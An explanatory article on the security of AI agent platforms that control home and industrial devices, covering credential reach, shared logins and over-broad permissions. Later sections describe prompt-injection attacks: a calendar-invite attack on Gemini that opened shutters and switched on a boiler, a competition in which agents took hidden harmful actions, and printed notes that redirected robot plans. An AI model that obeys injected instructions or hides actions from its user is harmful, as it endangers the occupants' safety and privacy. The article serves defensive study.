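# Security of shared AI agent platforms that control many physical devices

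## What is a shared agent platform for physical devices?

A shared agent platform for physical devices is a service that gives an AI program access to many pieces of equipment, such as the lights, locks, cameras and heating in a house or the robots in a warehouse. The owner connects the devices and authorizes the program once. The program can then read data from the devices and send them commands, and the owner can make requests in ordinary language instead of opening a separate app for each product.

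An agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. With the right tool, it can change a thermostat's setting, whereas a chatbot without tools can only explain how the thermostat works. The agent platform is the service that runs the agent and holds the access it uses. The agent usually reaches devices through a control hub, which is software or a cloud service, such as Google Home, that passes commands to devices from many makers. Amazon supplies both the agent and the hub, but in other homes they come from different companies.

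A shared agent platform creates a security problem because the login that lets an agent turn down the heating usually also gives it control of the lights and cameras. Anyone who takes over the agent or obtains its login may be able to control all of these devices.

### One request, link by link

Suppose someone at work connects Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to Google Home and types "turn the heating down". The thermostat comes from another company with its own cloud service. The request travels from the user to the agent, through a tool to the control hub, then to the thermostat maker's cloud and finally to the thermostat. Nearly every link requires a credential, meaning anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, key or token.

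Users sign in with their ordinary Claude login. Other agents accept weaker proof of identity. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, can take instructions through chat apps. In that setup, control of the chat account effectively serves as the login.

To adjust a thermostat, an AI agent such as Claude needs a tool, which is a function in another system that the agent can call to read or change something. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for finding and calling such tools. A company that wants agents to use its system sets up an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* defines as a proxy between an outside service and an AI application. The server supplies a list of tools and their descriptions, and the agent replies with a structured call that names a tool and gives its inputs.

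Google's server for the home offers five tools, according to Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026). `list_homes` returns the layout of the home, `list_home_resources` the devices in it, `list_home_states` their current condition and `list_home_history` their past events. `run_home_actions` operates the devices. For the heating request, an agent would probably look up the thermostat, read the present temperature and then call `run_home_actions` with a lower temperature, which the language model picks because the user didn't give a number.

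Claude's software sends an access token with each call. The token is a string that Google issued after the user signed in to a Google account and agreed to the connection, so Claude never needs the user's password. Such tokens are normally bearer tokens, which means the server accepts them from anyone who holds them. A token also has a scope, which is the set of devices and actions it covers. If the scope allowed only reading temperatures, the call to `run_home_actions` would fail.

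Google runs both the MCP server and the hub, so the handover between them happens inside its own systems, under the user's account. The hub then has to reach the maker's cloud. In its documentation for device makers, Google calls the service that receives a command and carries it out "fulfillment", and the step that links a user's Google account to their account with the maker "authentication". The user links the accounts once, when adding the thermostat to Google Home. The maker issues a second access token, this time to Google, and Google sends it with every command. The token is the same whether a person tapped a button in the app or an agent made the call.

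For the last link, the thermostat usually keeps a connection open to the maker's cloud, because most home routers block incoming connections. The thermostat identifies itself with a key or certificate that the maker installed at the factory or created during setup, and the cloud presents its own certificate. The cloud then sends the command over this connection, and the thermostat lowers its target temperature.

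Some routes are shorter. Google makes the Nest thermostats, so for those, the hub and the maker's cloud belong to one company. A hub can also command some devices over the home network, without any maker's cloud, if they support Matter, an industry standard that lets products of different brands work together. The credential is then a certificate issued when the device and hub were paired. Shah (2025) announced a local MCP server for ESP RainMaker, the device platform of the chipmaker Espressif. Agents such as Claude Desktop can use this server to query and control RainMaker devices without a general-purpose hub like Google Home.

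Each check covers a single link. The thermostat verifies the maker's cloud, the maker's cloud verifies the token Google presents, and Google verifies the token Claude presents. None of these checks establishes that the user wanted the heating turned down, so a false command from the agent reaches the thermostat with valid credentials at every link.

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. A system can be strict about one and lax about the other. An example is ha-mcp, a community-built MCP server for Home Assistant, the open-source control hub that owners run themselves. According to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, an operator can put an outside identity provider in front of the server so that each person has to log in. Everyone who logs in then shares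 the server's one set of Home Assistant credentials, so Home Assistant treats the owner and a house guest as the same user with the same powers.

### Google Home MCP

Google opened Home MCP, its MCP server for the home, to early access on September 16, 2026. Until then, owners who talked to Google Home through an AI system mostly used Google's Gemini. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that any agent that supports MCP can now connect. The four agents Google named are Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity. Gemini still reaches the devices directly. Shivam points out in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* that this creates two separate paths into the same home, one for Gemini and one for other agents.

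The server translates between AI agents and Google Home, which controls the devices. An agent sends a request in MCP format, Google Home carries it out, and the server returns the result in a form that a language model can read. Much of the traffic is information. Google's early testers had agents summarize footage from several cameras, find clips showing what the children did when they got home, and count the loads of laundry in a week. They also had an agent announce through a Google Home speaker that it had finished a long task, and had agents build control panels to replace the one in Google's app. This access reveals when the house is empty, which a burglar could exploit even if the agent never operates a device.

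Setup is laborious. By Constantin's account, the user creates a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for software developers, and switches on the Home API, which lets programs reach Google Home. The user then configures a consent screen and obtains a client ID and secret, which identify the agent's software to Google. Google suggests that users ask the agent itself to do the configuration, but when Constantin looked, the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test version of the server. Access was limited to subscribers in the United States on the Premium Advanced plan, in English. Digital Trends gives the price as $20 a month or $200 a year. The laborious setup and limited access keep the number of connected homes small for now. The setup also requires early users to handle developer credentials, which most householders have never had to look after.

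According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), an update dated November 11, 2026 let agents view, create and change automations, which are stored rules such as "at sunset, switch on the porch light". It also let them read and control more kinds of equipment, including thermostats, fans, robot vacuums, kitchen appliances, car chargers and smoke and carbon monoxide detectors. At the launch, Constantin had written that a connected agent reaches every device, and Mynavi News had named the Nest thermostat among them. The November additions suggest that early control was less complete, and that the heating request above may have worked properly only from November.

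Automations matter more for security than the extra devices do. A command to a thermostat takes effect while the agent is working, and someone may notice. An automation is stored in the hub and runs later, when no agent is connected. Agents can edit rules the owner made in the Google Home app as well as rules created through MCP, but they cannot delete any, as TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* also reports.

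Google blocks some sensitive actions, such as unlocking doors, and warns in its documentation that a connection can result in "unexpected or even undesired" behavior. The warning is about agents that make mistakes, but it applies even more to an agent under someone else's influence.

### How the other home platforms compare

Amazon's approach is more closed than Google's. Google offers outsiders an interface, while Amazon makes its own assistant, Alexa+, the main agent for its services and the devices that work with them. A user can tell Alexa+ that a room is too hot, and it turns on the air conditioner without the user naming the device or giving a command. According to Shivam, it can also learn a household's routines and recognize its members. The two approaches differ in security because they differ in who runs the agent. An owner who links Claude or OpenClaw to Google Home depends on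 two organizations, or on one organization and a home computer, to keep the access safe. With Alexa+, Amazon controls the agent, the hub and the account, so an attacker has no outside agent's token to steal but also doesn't have to get past a second company's checks.

Samsung's SmartThings hub had 470 million registered users and certified products from more than 430 brands in October 2026, according to Samsung figures reported in Prim.hu's *A Samsung okosotthona mostantól tudja, mire van szükséged* (2026). The user figure overstates how many households depend on the service on a given day, because it counts registered users rather than homes in active use. Samsung spreads its AI across the appliances, the hub and its assistant Bixby. An autumn update let the SmartThings app control compatible devices over the home Wi-Fi when the internet is down. According to *Samsung Gives SmartThings A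 Refresh With New Features, Faster Local Controls*, the app switches automatically between local and cloud control, depending on whether the user's phone is at home. Anyone who can log in from elsewhere can still use the cloud route.

Apple keeps to its own products as well, with its assistant Siri working through the Home app.

Unlike all of these, Home Assistant runs on a hub that the owner operates, typically a small computer in the house, and no company holds a central account for every customer. It also has an MCP server. The setup guide, *Model Context Protocol*, covers Claude, ChatGPT and several coding agents, and the user approves each connection by logging in to the Home Assistant instance. However, Claude connects from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user has the desktop app, so the owner has to make the self-hosted hub reachable from the internet.

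Home Assistant lets users choose, device by device, what an agent may see, as Shivam describes, but only for one set of tools. By default, the server's main address gives an agent every set, including one that can read all logs and history and perform any action. Connecting to that address requires an administrator's account. A newcomer who follows the recommended steps therefore gives an agent more power over the home than Google's server allows, although an owner can change the options to give it much less.

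### Robot fleets, shops and factories

The same request path can be used outside the home. In a warehouse, the user is a dispatcher who asks for a delivery to be cleared from the loading dock, and the hub is a fleet manager, the program that assigns jobs to robots and keeps them out of each other's way. VDA 5050, an interface standard from the German car industry, lets one fleet manager send orders to driverless vehicles from several makers, roughly as Matter does for light bulbs. In a chain of shops, each freezer has a controller, each branch has a gateway, and head office staff can adjust temperatures in all the branches through a supplier's cloud service. Placing an agent with a token in front of the fleet manager or the freezer service creates the structure already described.

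In a business, the credential often belongs to a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person, and it may stay valid for years because replacing it would interrupt work. The last link, to the device itself, can also be less secure than in a home. Factories run valves and motors with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that take settings from a supervisory system. Many still accept commands over Modbus, a 1979 protocol that has no authentication in its original form. Such a controller carries out any command it receives over the network, so security depends on earlier checks.

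Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, expect agents to spread through drones, medical devices, vehicles and production lines. Their article mostly argues for how engineers should design such systems, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants to build than of what it has installed. In their design, machines react to immediate events on their own, and the cloud supplies strategy, learning and large-scale coordination. A robot could then stop for a person without waiting for a server, but the cloud would remain a central layer that can give every machine a new goal. They also argue that security among agents becomes a matter of delegated authority, meaning who has allowed whom to act on their behalf.

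### Why owners accept the arrangement, and how attackers can use it

Owners connect agents to their devices because controlling each device separately is tedious. Connected devices developed as what Morabito and Tatipamula call "thousands of disconnected ecosystems", each with its own app, account and commands. Hubs removed some of this work, and an agent removes more, since the user no longer has to remember which app controls which device or what the device is called.

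The larger gain is in tasks that no single maker's app can do. The request "Is the house locked? If so, turn off everything outside" involves locks from one company and lights from another. Answering what happened while the family was away requires combining data from cameras, door sensors and the history of the lights. In a warehouse, a late truck may affect the robots, the dock doors and the charging schedule. An agent can handle such requests only if it has access to all the devices involved, so an owner who restricts that access for safety also makes the agent less useful.

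An attacker can enter this structure through the agent, its credential or a trusted integration. Taking over the agent requires no stolen password, because prompt injection may be enough. In prompt injection, the attacker puts commands in text the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. The agent treats the text as an instruction and sends the attacker's commands with its own valid token. An attacker who has copied the token can bypass the agent and call the MCP server from another computer for as long as the token works.

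A trusted integration is an add-on, connector or supplier's service that the platform has given standing access. One example is the package ha-mcp, which must hold Home Assistant credentials to work. An attacker who corrupts such a package, or breaks into the company that supplies a connector, gains the access the owner has already approved, without anyone having to log in again.

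## How much can one credential reach?

What an attacker gains from any of these entry points depends on the credential behind it, and a credential's name doesn't reliably show how much it can reach. An email password doesn't directly control any devices, but someone who has it may be able to reset the hub's password and then unlock the front door. Working out a credential's reach therefore means tracing every other account and device it can lead to.

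### Reach as a graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them, called edges. In a graph of a home, the nodes are credentials, services and device actions such as "unlock the front door". An edge runs from *x* to *y* if anyone who holds *x* can use or obtain *y*. The reach of a credential *c* is then

reach(*c*) = every device action *a* for which a path of edges leads from *c* to *a*

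and the path can have any number of steps.

*User Account Access Graphs* (2019) introduced a formal model of a person's accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents, with algorithms that search the whole setup for weaknesses. Adding device actions as end points extends the method to a house or warehouse.

A single edge can't represent a login that needs two things at once. If a hub requires a password and a code from the owner's phone, the password alone doesn't give access. According to *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, account access graphs can represent both this kind of requirement and alternative routes such as account recovery. The calculation starts with a list of whatever the attacker stole, then repeatedly adds any node for which the list already contains everything that at least one route requires. When a full pass adds nothing, the device actions on the list are the ones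 the attacker can reach.

### A home with 30 devices

A hypothetical home has devices from four makers: 12 lights from the first, 6 plugs from the second, 4 cameras and 2 locks from the third, and a boiler and 5 shutters from the fourth. The owner has an account with each maker and has linked all four accounts to one hub, so the hub holds a token for each maker's cloud.

The login for the lighting maker reaches 12 devices. The lighting cloud receives commands from the hub but cannot send it any, so a thief with this login cannot reach the locks through the hub. A hub token that covers only lights and plugs reaches 12 + 6 = 18 devices. A hub administrator's token reaches 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30 devices and also lets its holder change the hub's configuration.

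An administrator's power to create new accounts and tokens matters more than the extra 12 devices, because each new one can have the same reach as the original. If an attacker has already made a second token, they can still reach all 30 devices after the owner cancels the stolen one.

Now suppose the hub sends its password-reset link to the owner's mailbox. This adds an edge from the mailbox to the administrator's login, which raises the mailbox's reach from zero to 30 devices plus the configuration. The other figures stay the same because the lighting login and the two hub tokens don't give access to the mailbox.

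| Stolen credential | Devices reached | Can change the hub's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting maker's login | 12 | No |
| Hub token for lights and plugs | 18 | No |
| Hub administrator's token | 30 | Yes |
| Mailbox, if it cannot reset the hub password | 0 | No |
| Mailbox, if it can | 30 | Yes |

Li, Wang and Sun describe in *Email as a Master Key* how password resets by email make one mailbox a single point of failure for a person's other accounts. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) point out in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* that the links between accounts differ from person to person, so generic security advice does little to fix them.

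Suppose the owner of the invented home follows such advice and adds a phone code to the hub's login and its reset procedure. The attacker can no longer use the mailbox to get into the hub, so the hub's configuration is protected. But the four makers probably send their own reset links to the same mailbox. If none of them asks for a code, the attacker can reset those logins one by one and still reach all 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30 devices.

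Stored automations add edges that are easy to miss. For example, a rule in the hub might close the shutters whenever the hall light comes on after dark. Someone with only the lighting login could then switch on the hall light after dark, and the hub would close the five shutters using its own token. With this rule, the lighting login reaches 17 devices, although it can only close the five shutters, not open them.

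Counting devices is a rough measure of a credential's reach. On a hub that doesn't let agents unlock doors, such as Google's, an agent's token might still let it lock a door or check whether it is locked, and a device count would treat that lock the same as one the agent could unlock. The count also treats a plug that powers a lamp the same as one that powers a space heater.

### Identity pooling in ha-mcp

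The calculation so far assumes that each credential belongs to one person. That assumption fails for the ha-mcp server when everyone who logs in shares its one Home Assistant credential. This is identity pooling, in which many people authenticate separately but the system that controls the devices treats them as a single user.

That user normally has broad permissions, because in the recommended installation the owner chooses an administrator account for the server to act as. HA-MCP's page gives the scope as "Everything in Home Assistant" and lists 87 tools, many of which change the configuration instead of operating a device. The tools can edit automations, remove devices, manage backups and restart the system.

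Suppose the hub in the 30-device home is Home Assistant, and five people log in through ha-mcp. The owner wants a guest to control only the 12 lights. If the shared credential is the only limit, all five logins, including the guest's, give administrator access to all 30 devices and the configuration.

Pooling also gives an attacker more logins to steal, and the locks and the boiler are only as well protected as the login of the least careful household member. If each of the five people had a 2% chance of having a login stolen in a given year, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The 2% is made up, but the risk clearly rises with each added login.

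A shared credential also makes it harder to tell who made a change. Home Assistant can record only the account that the server used. HA-MCP's page warns that if the owner set up ha-mcp with a token from a personal account, the server's changes appear under the owner's name. If a thief used the guest's login to unlock the door, the record would show the owner's name. The page recommends a separate account for the server as safer. This distinguishes the agents' changes from the owner's, but it doesn't show which of the five people was behind a command. To find out, the owner would have to compare the time of the command with the identity provider's login records, which might not identify the person if two people were connected at that time.

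Sharing one Home Assistant token also makes it harder to respond to a stolen login. If the owner knows that the stolen login is the guest's, they can block the guest at the identity provider. Otherwise the quick remedy is to cancel the shared token, which disconnects everyone.

The standard mode of ha-mcp has no separate logins. Clients connect through a secret web address, which works like a bearer token. According to HA-MCP's security policy, everyone who shares the address gets identical access, because the developers designed this mode for a single operator. Another mode ties each user to that user's own Home Assistant token, so shared access is optional. The policy is also right that ha-mcp can do whatever the operator's token allows, but nothing more. The risk is greater with the outside identity provider, because giving each user a personal login can easily suggest that each user's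 access has its own limits.

A server can record what each user does without limiting what they can do. According to its listing on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, another Home Assistant MCP server logs every call with the user's ID, the tool and the outcome. By default only administrators can use it, but if the owner lets other users in, each of them gets the same access through the tools as an administrator. A guest could then unlock a door, although the owner could see from the log who did it.

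openHAB, another open-source control hub, ties each token to the user who created it. According to openHAB's instructions for connecting agents, the assistant can do whatever that user can do. The person creating the token can enter a scope, and leaving the field blank gives full access. In the invented home, an administrator who skips that field creates a token that reaches 30 devices for an agent that may only ever dim the lights.

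These details affect more than a few hobbyists. Socket, a company that checks software packages for security problems, listed about 70,000 weekly downloads of *ha-mcp* around the start of August 2026. The number of homes using it is certainly smaller, since one installation can download the package many times.

### Excess permission before agents

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) measured how far credentials for Samsung's SmartThings hub exceeded their purpose, well before language models could control home devices. Outside developers wrote small programs for the hub, called SmartApps, which ran in the SmartThings cloud. Apps requested "capabilities", which were bundles of commands and readings. The lock capability, for example, covered both locking and unlocking.

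The researchers downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 SmartApps available in July 2015. They wrote a program that analyzed the code without running it (static analysis), listed the commands and readings each app used, and compared them with those the app had permission to use. They also examined 132 device handlers, the pieces of software that represent physical devices in the SmartThings cloud.

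The researchers found excess permission in two forms. In 276 apps (55%), the developer had requested a capability and used only part of it. For example, an app that locked the door automatically needed only the "lock" command but also received "unlock". In 213 apps (43%), the app received whole capabilities that it had never requested, because choosing a device for an app gave the app everything that device could do. An app that asked to read a door lock's battery level could therefore also open the lock and set its codes. An app could have both faults, so the percentages cannot be added. When there were too many possible device combinations to test, the researchers assumed the ones with the fewest capabilities, so the 43% is a low estimate.

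SmartThings automatically granted the excess access that came with choosing a device, so developers could not avoid it. Fernandes and colleagues found 68 apps that relied on this access, using commands from capabilities they had never requested. One wake-up app, for example, changed the color of the lights as well as their brightness. Removing the excess access would have broken those 68 apps.

To show that the excess was dangerous, the team built a battery monitor that waited for someone to set a new door code, read the code from the lock's messages and sent it out by text message. In a survey of 22 SmartThings users, more than 70% said they would be interested in such an app and would give it access to a door lock, while only 14% thought it could steal the code. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people judge an app by its purpose. The team also used a stolen token to plant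 a new door code through an app that only let users lock and unlock the door. In another test, an app with no permissions faked a sensor reading, and a legitimate app responded by setting off the alarm. This attack used the same kind of edge as the hall light and the shutters.

The researchers reported the flaws to SmartThings in December 2015, and shortly before the paper came out in May 2016 they could still steal a lock's code.

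The other measurement concerns trigger-action services, which run rules such as "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off the oven". The best known is IFTTT, short for "If This Then That". To run this rule, IFTTT holds one token for the alarm service and another for the oven service. In *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) briefly surveyed seven such platforms and looked closely at the tokens IFTTT held for three services. All three tokens allowed more than IFTTT's rules could use. For example, IFTTT let users arm and disarm the alarm in MyFox, a home security system, but its MyFox token could also stop the cameras from recording, turn on the heaters and switch electrical devices on and off.

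Three services are a small sample, but *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same work, reports a larger test. The team obtained tokens with the same scope as IFTTT's own and used them to call 941 functions across 24 services. They repeated each call with a deliberately invalid token and compared the two error messages to tell whether the real token had permission. For 18 of the 24 services (75%), including 10 of the 16 that controlled physical devices, the token allowed functions that IFTTT did not need. About two-thirds of all the functions that the tokens allowed were not used in any rule IFTTT offered. The 75% does not describe IFTTT as a whole, because the 24 services were not a random sample. IFTTT connected to 297 services at the time, and the team could run this test on only 69 of them.

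Users had to either accept every permission or refuse the connection for 122 of the 128 services whose permission screens the team recorded.

These results show that what a rule needs, what the platform offers in its menus and what the token allows can all differ. IFTTT left file deletion out of its Google Drive menu because it was too risky, but the token could still delete files. Agents can have the same problem. If an owner removes a tool from an agent's list, the agent can no longer use it, but someone who copies the agent's token can still perform the action directly if the token allows it.

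Fernandes and colleagues also concluded in their 2018 paper that an attacker who broke into IFTTT, which had 11 million users, would have access to all of those users' tokens. They inferred this from the platform's design and did not report such a break-in. They proposed giving each rule its own token, which could, for example, set one thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and do nothing else. The service that carries out the action would also require proof that the triggering event had recently happened. In their prototype, this added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule.

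### What has changed since

The percentages describe software from 2015 and 2016, so they can't be taken as rates for today's platforms. Samsung has since retired the system that ran those SmartApps. SmartThings is also much larger now. Its Android app had between 100,000 and 500,000 installations in March 2016, and Samsung now reports 470 million registered users, although installations and registered users are different measures.

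*Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger-action platform that mimics IFTTT but keeps users' data confidential and the results of its rules correct, even though it runs on public cloud servers. *Ruledger* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes another design meant to guarantee that such platforms execute rules faithfully. Both are research designs, and the recommended setup for ha-mcp still starts with an administrator's account.

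The larger change is that an agent has no fixed purpose. The 2016 study could subtract the commands an app used from the commands it was allowed, because the app's code determined which commands it would ever use. An agent's commands depend on the next request. It may need only the boiler in the morning and the cameras, locks and lights at night. An owner who wants to avoid reconnecting it for each task will give it access to everything from the start.

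*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as typically having uniform access to all of their tools, whether or not the current task requires them. This claim has weaker support than the findings of the SmartThings and IFTTT studies, which Fernandes led. It comes from a review of the field with 11 case studies of attacks, mostly on coding assistants and chatbots, and the paper does not count how many agents fit the description. The claim does match the home products, where Google's single tool `run_home_actions` covers every device an agent can operate. The review quotes OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors that the current task needs, which leaves users to limit the access themselves. In the invented home, "turn the heating down" requires one action on one boiler, but an agent that holds the hub administrator's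 token can also reach the other 29 devices and the configuration while it carries out that request.

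## How can text that an agent reads end up moving devices?

Prompt injection lets an attacker use an agent's access without stealing its token, and a few words in a meeting title may be enough to do it.

This works because a language model receives everything as a single sequence of text. The developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the results of each tool call arrive one after another, and the model infers from the wording which parts to act on. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to this mixing of instructions with outside data, since no reliable mechanism keeps the two apart. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into the name field of a web form. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can mark outside text and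 train a model to ignore instructions in it, but that only makes the attack less likely to work.

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the malicious instruction and indirect when it comes from something the agent looks up. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to the indirect kind: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content, which can change what the agent does even though nobody has given the source any authority over it.

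Suppose an attacker sends an owner a calendar invitation whose title reads like a request to change the heating, and the owner then asks the agent about tomorrow's appointments. If the model treats the title as a request, the agent sends the command with its own token, and the command passes every check on the way to the thermostat. A stronger password or a phone code would not help, because the attacker never logs in. In the reach graph, the agent adds an edge from "can send this person an invitation" to every device action among its tools. The attacker has less freedom than someone who steals the token, because the attacker has to go through the agent.

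### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this on the public versions of Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who has only a laptop, the victim's email address and roughly the skills of a computer science graduate. The attacker can email the victim, send a calendar invitation or share a document. Depending on the victim's settings, the calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the victim responds.

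At the time, a central model called the orchestrator planned Gemini's work and passed tasks to specialized agents for the calendar, email, the home and the phone's apps. Google designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working material private and returned only its output. The calendar agent therefore could not operate a boiler itself.

The attack got around both restrictions in two steps. First, when the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned a list to the orchestrator that included the event title written by the attacker. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user gave an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant, and then operate a device. When the user gave such a reply, the orchestrator called the home agent. Because of the delay, the device command came directly after a message from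 the real user rather than after the calendar lookup, so a check that examined one step at a time would have been unlikely to stop it.

In Gemini's mobile app, the researchers used such invitations to open windows, switch on a boiler and control the lights. OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* reports that in a Tel Aviv apartment, the lights went out, the boiler came on and the shutters over four windows rolled up. The paper refers to windows opening, which would be a different security risk, because a raised shutter exposes the room to view but leaves the glass as a barrier to burglars.

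By November 2024, Google already barred Gemini from some actions on gates, cameras, locks and doors, according to documentation quoted by Willison (2024). Gemini could control lights, power, climate equipment and window coverings, and the apartment attacks needed only these types of device.

The study covers 14 scenarios, including some in which Gemini started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, or sent meeting titles to an outside server. The researchers did not run new demonstrations of all 14. They took the disinformation scenario from another researcher's earlier work, and they describe a self-spreading worm as something attackers could build from the email attack.

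### The 73% rating

To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a cybersecurity standard from the car industry. Each scenario received an impact score, equal to the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. It also received a likelihood score, which is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks. By the paper's description, the device attacks scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction:

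(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The "very likely" band starts at 2.4. A grid then combined likelihood with impact to give the risk.

The researchers rated opening the windows as critical, mainly because someone could photograph the resident through them. They rated the burglary risk one level lower, as severe. Attacks on the boiler and the lights had only a moderate impact, but they were easy enough to be rated high risk. "Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is, so the ratings don't estimate how many people will suffer one.

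The paper rates four scenarios as critical risks, two as very high and four as high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The published figure of 73% probably counts the Zoom attack twice, giving 11 of 15, because the results table lists two routes for it. The discrepancy is harmless. The result is also fairly stable, since the same ten scenarios would still rate high or worse if every scenario dropped one likelihood band.

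### Google's fixes and the second rating

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and presented them at the Black Hat security conference that August. According to Google's full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair also publish on the study's website, Gemini now asks for explicit approval before risky operations, including device control. Google also says that a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, filters out malicious instructions, and that Gemini handles suspicious links more strictly. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported the same measures.

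Google says in its statement that it reran the original attacks and many variations and confirmed that the defenses held, but it gives no success rates there. It also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on a working product.

The approval step probably matters most for devices, because even if an injection succeeds, the shutters stay down until someone agrees to raise them. But the statement covers only Gemini-powered assistants. Google gave outside agents access to the home more than a year later, and an owner who connects Claude or OpenClaw can't assume the same approval step applies.

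Nassi and colleagues then rated the risks again, assuming five defenses of their own choosing:

- keeping each agent's context private
- limiting how agents and tools can trigger one another
- filtering inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text
- asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside data

They judged that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialized processors, knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. The likelihood score fell to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, about 1.17. The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any of the six ratings would have moved the attacks into the next band. The last column of the table applies the paper's grid to that case.

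| Device action | First rating | With the five defenses | With one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium | High |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low | Medium |
| Controlling the lights | High | Low | Medium |

The second rating shows how far the risk would fall if the five defenses made attacks as hard as the researchers assumed. That assumption is untested, because nobody attacked a system that had the defenses. The rating also doesn't measure the effect of Google's fixes, which only partly overlap with the five. Part of the assumed benefit is doubtful because Gemini already kept agents' contexts private and let only the orchestrator start other agents when the attack succeeded. A limit on how many agents can run in one step might also miss an attack that waits for the user's next message. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from the comparison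 and the confirmation.

### Tests on agents with tools

A better test lets attackers adapt to the system they are attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included home automation, and one attack tried to make the agent activate a garage door. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. After such an attack, an owner away from home would not learn from the agent's reply that the garage was open.

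The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents that called tools succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, but this group covered shopping, healthcare and finance as well as home automation, so the figure is not specific to home automation.

These rates could overstate or understate the real risk. Participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, and the organizers asked vendors to switch off their protective filters. But the rates also count every failed draft, and a real attacker can practice in private and send only the version that works. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the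 other models, depending on the model. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. The models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe the newest agents, but Dziemian and colleagues reasonably conclude that training alone is not a sufficient defense.

### Text in front of a robot's camera

A robot that plans from camera images can also follow instructions written on a piece of paper in view of the camera. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace containing three colored baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They gave each photograph to a model with a command, such as to put a banana in the blue basket, and checked whether the model's plan followed the command or the note. They tested 20 hostile notes and one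 harmless one on three models, in 5,670 trials.

The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes worded like ordinary labels never worked, while notes worded as orders from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands did not reliably reduce failures. When the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, Gemini's failure rate rose to 41.2%, apparently because the note could then replace that rule.

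In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. The model had read the text correctly and given it too much authority, so better eyesight would not solve the problem. The team tried three defenses, with these success rates for the attacker:

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
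| Having the model check the plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack, but a warehouse robot needs to read shelf labels to be useful. The models are also old, and the researchers scored written plans without moving the arm. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% with text placed in real surroundings, and the attack worked from different viewing angles. Attacks from farther away needed larger lettering.

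### From a changed plan to a moving machine

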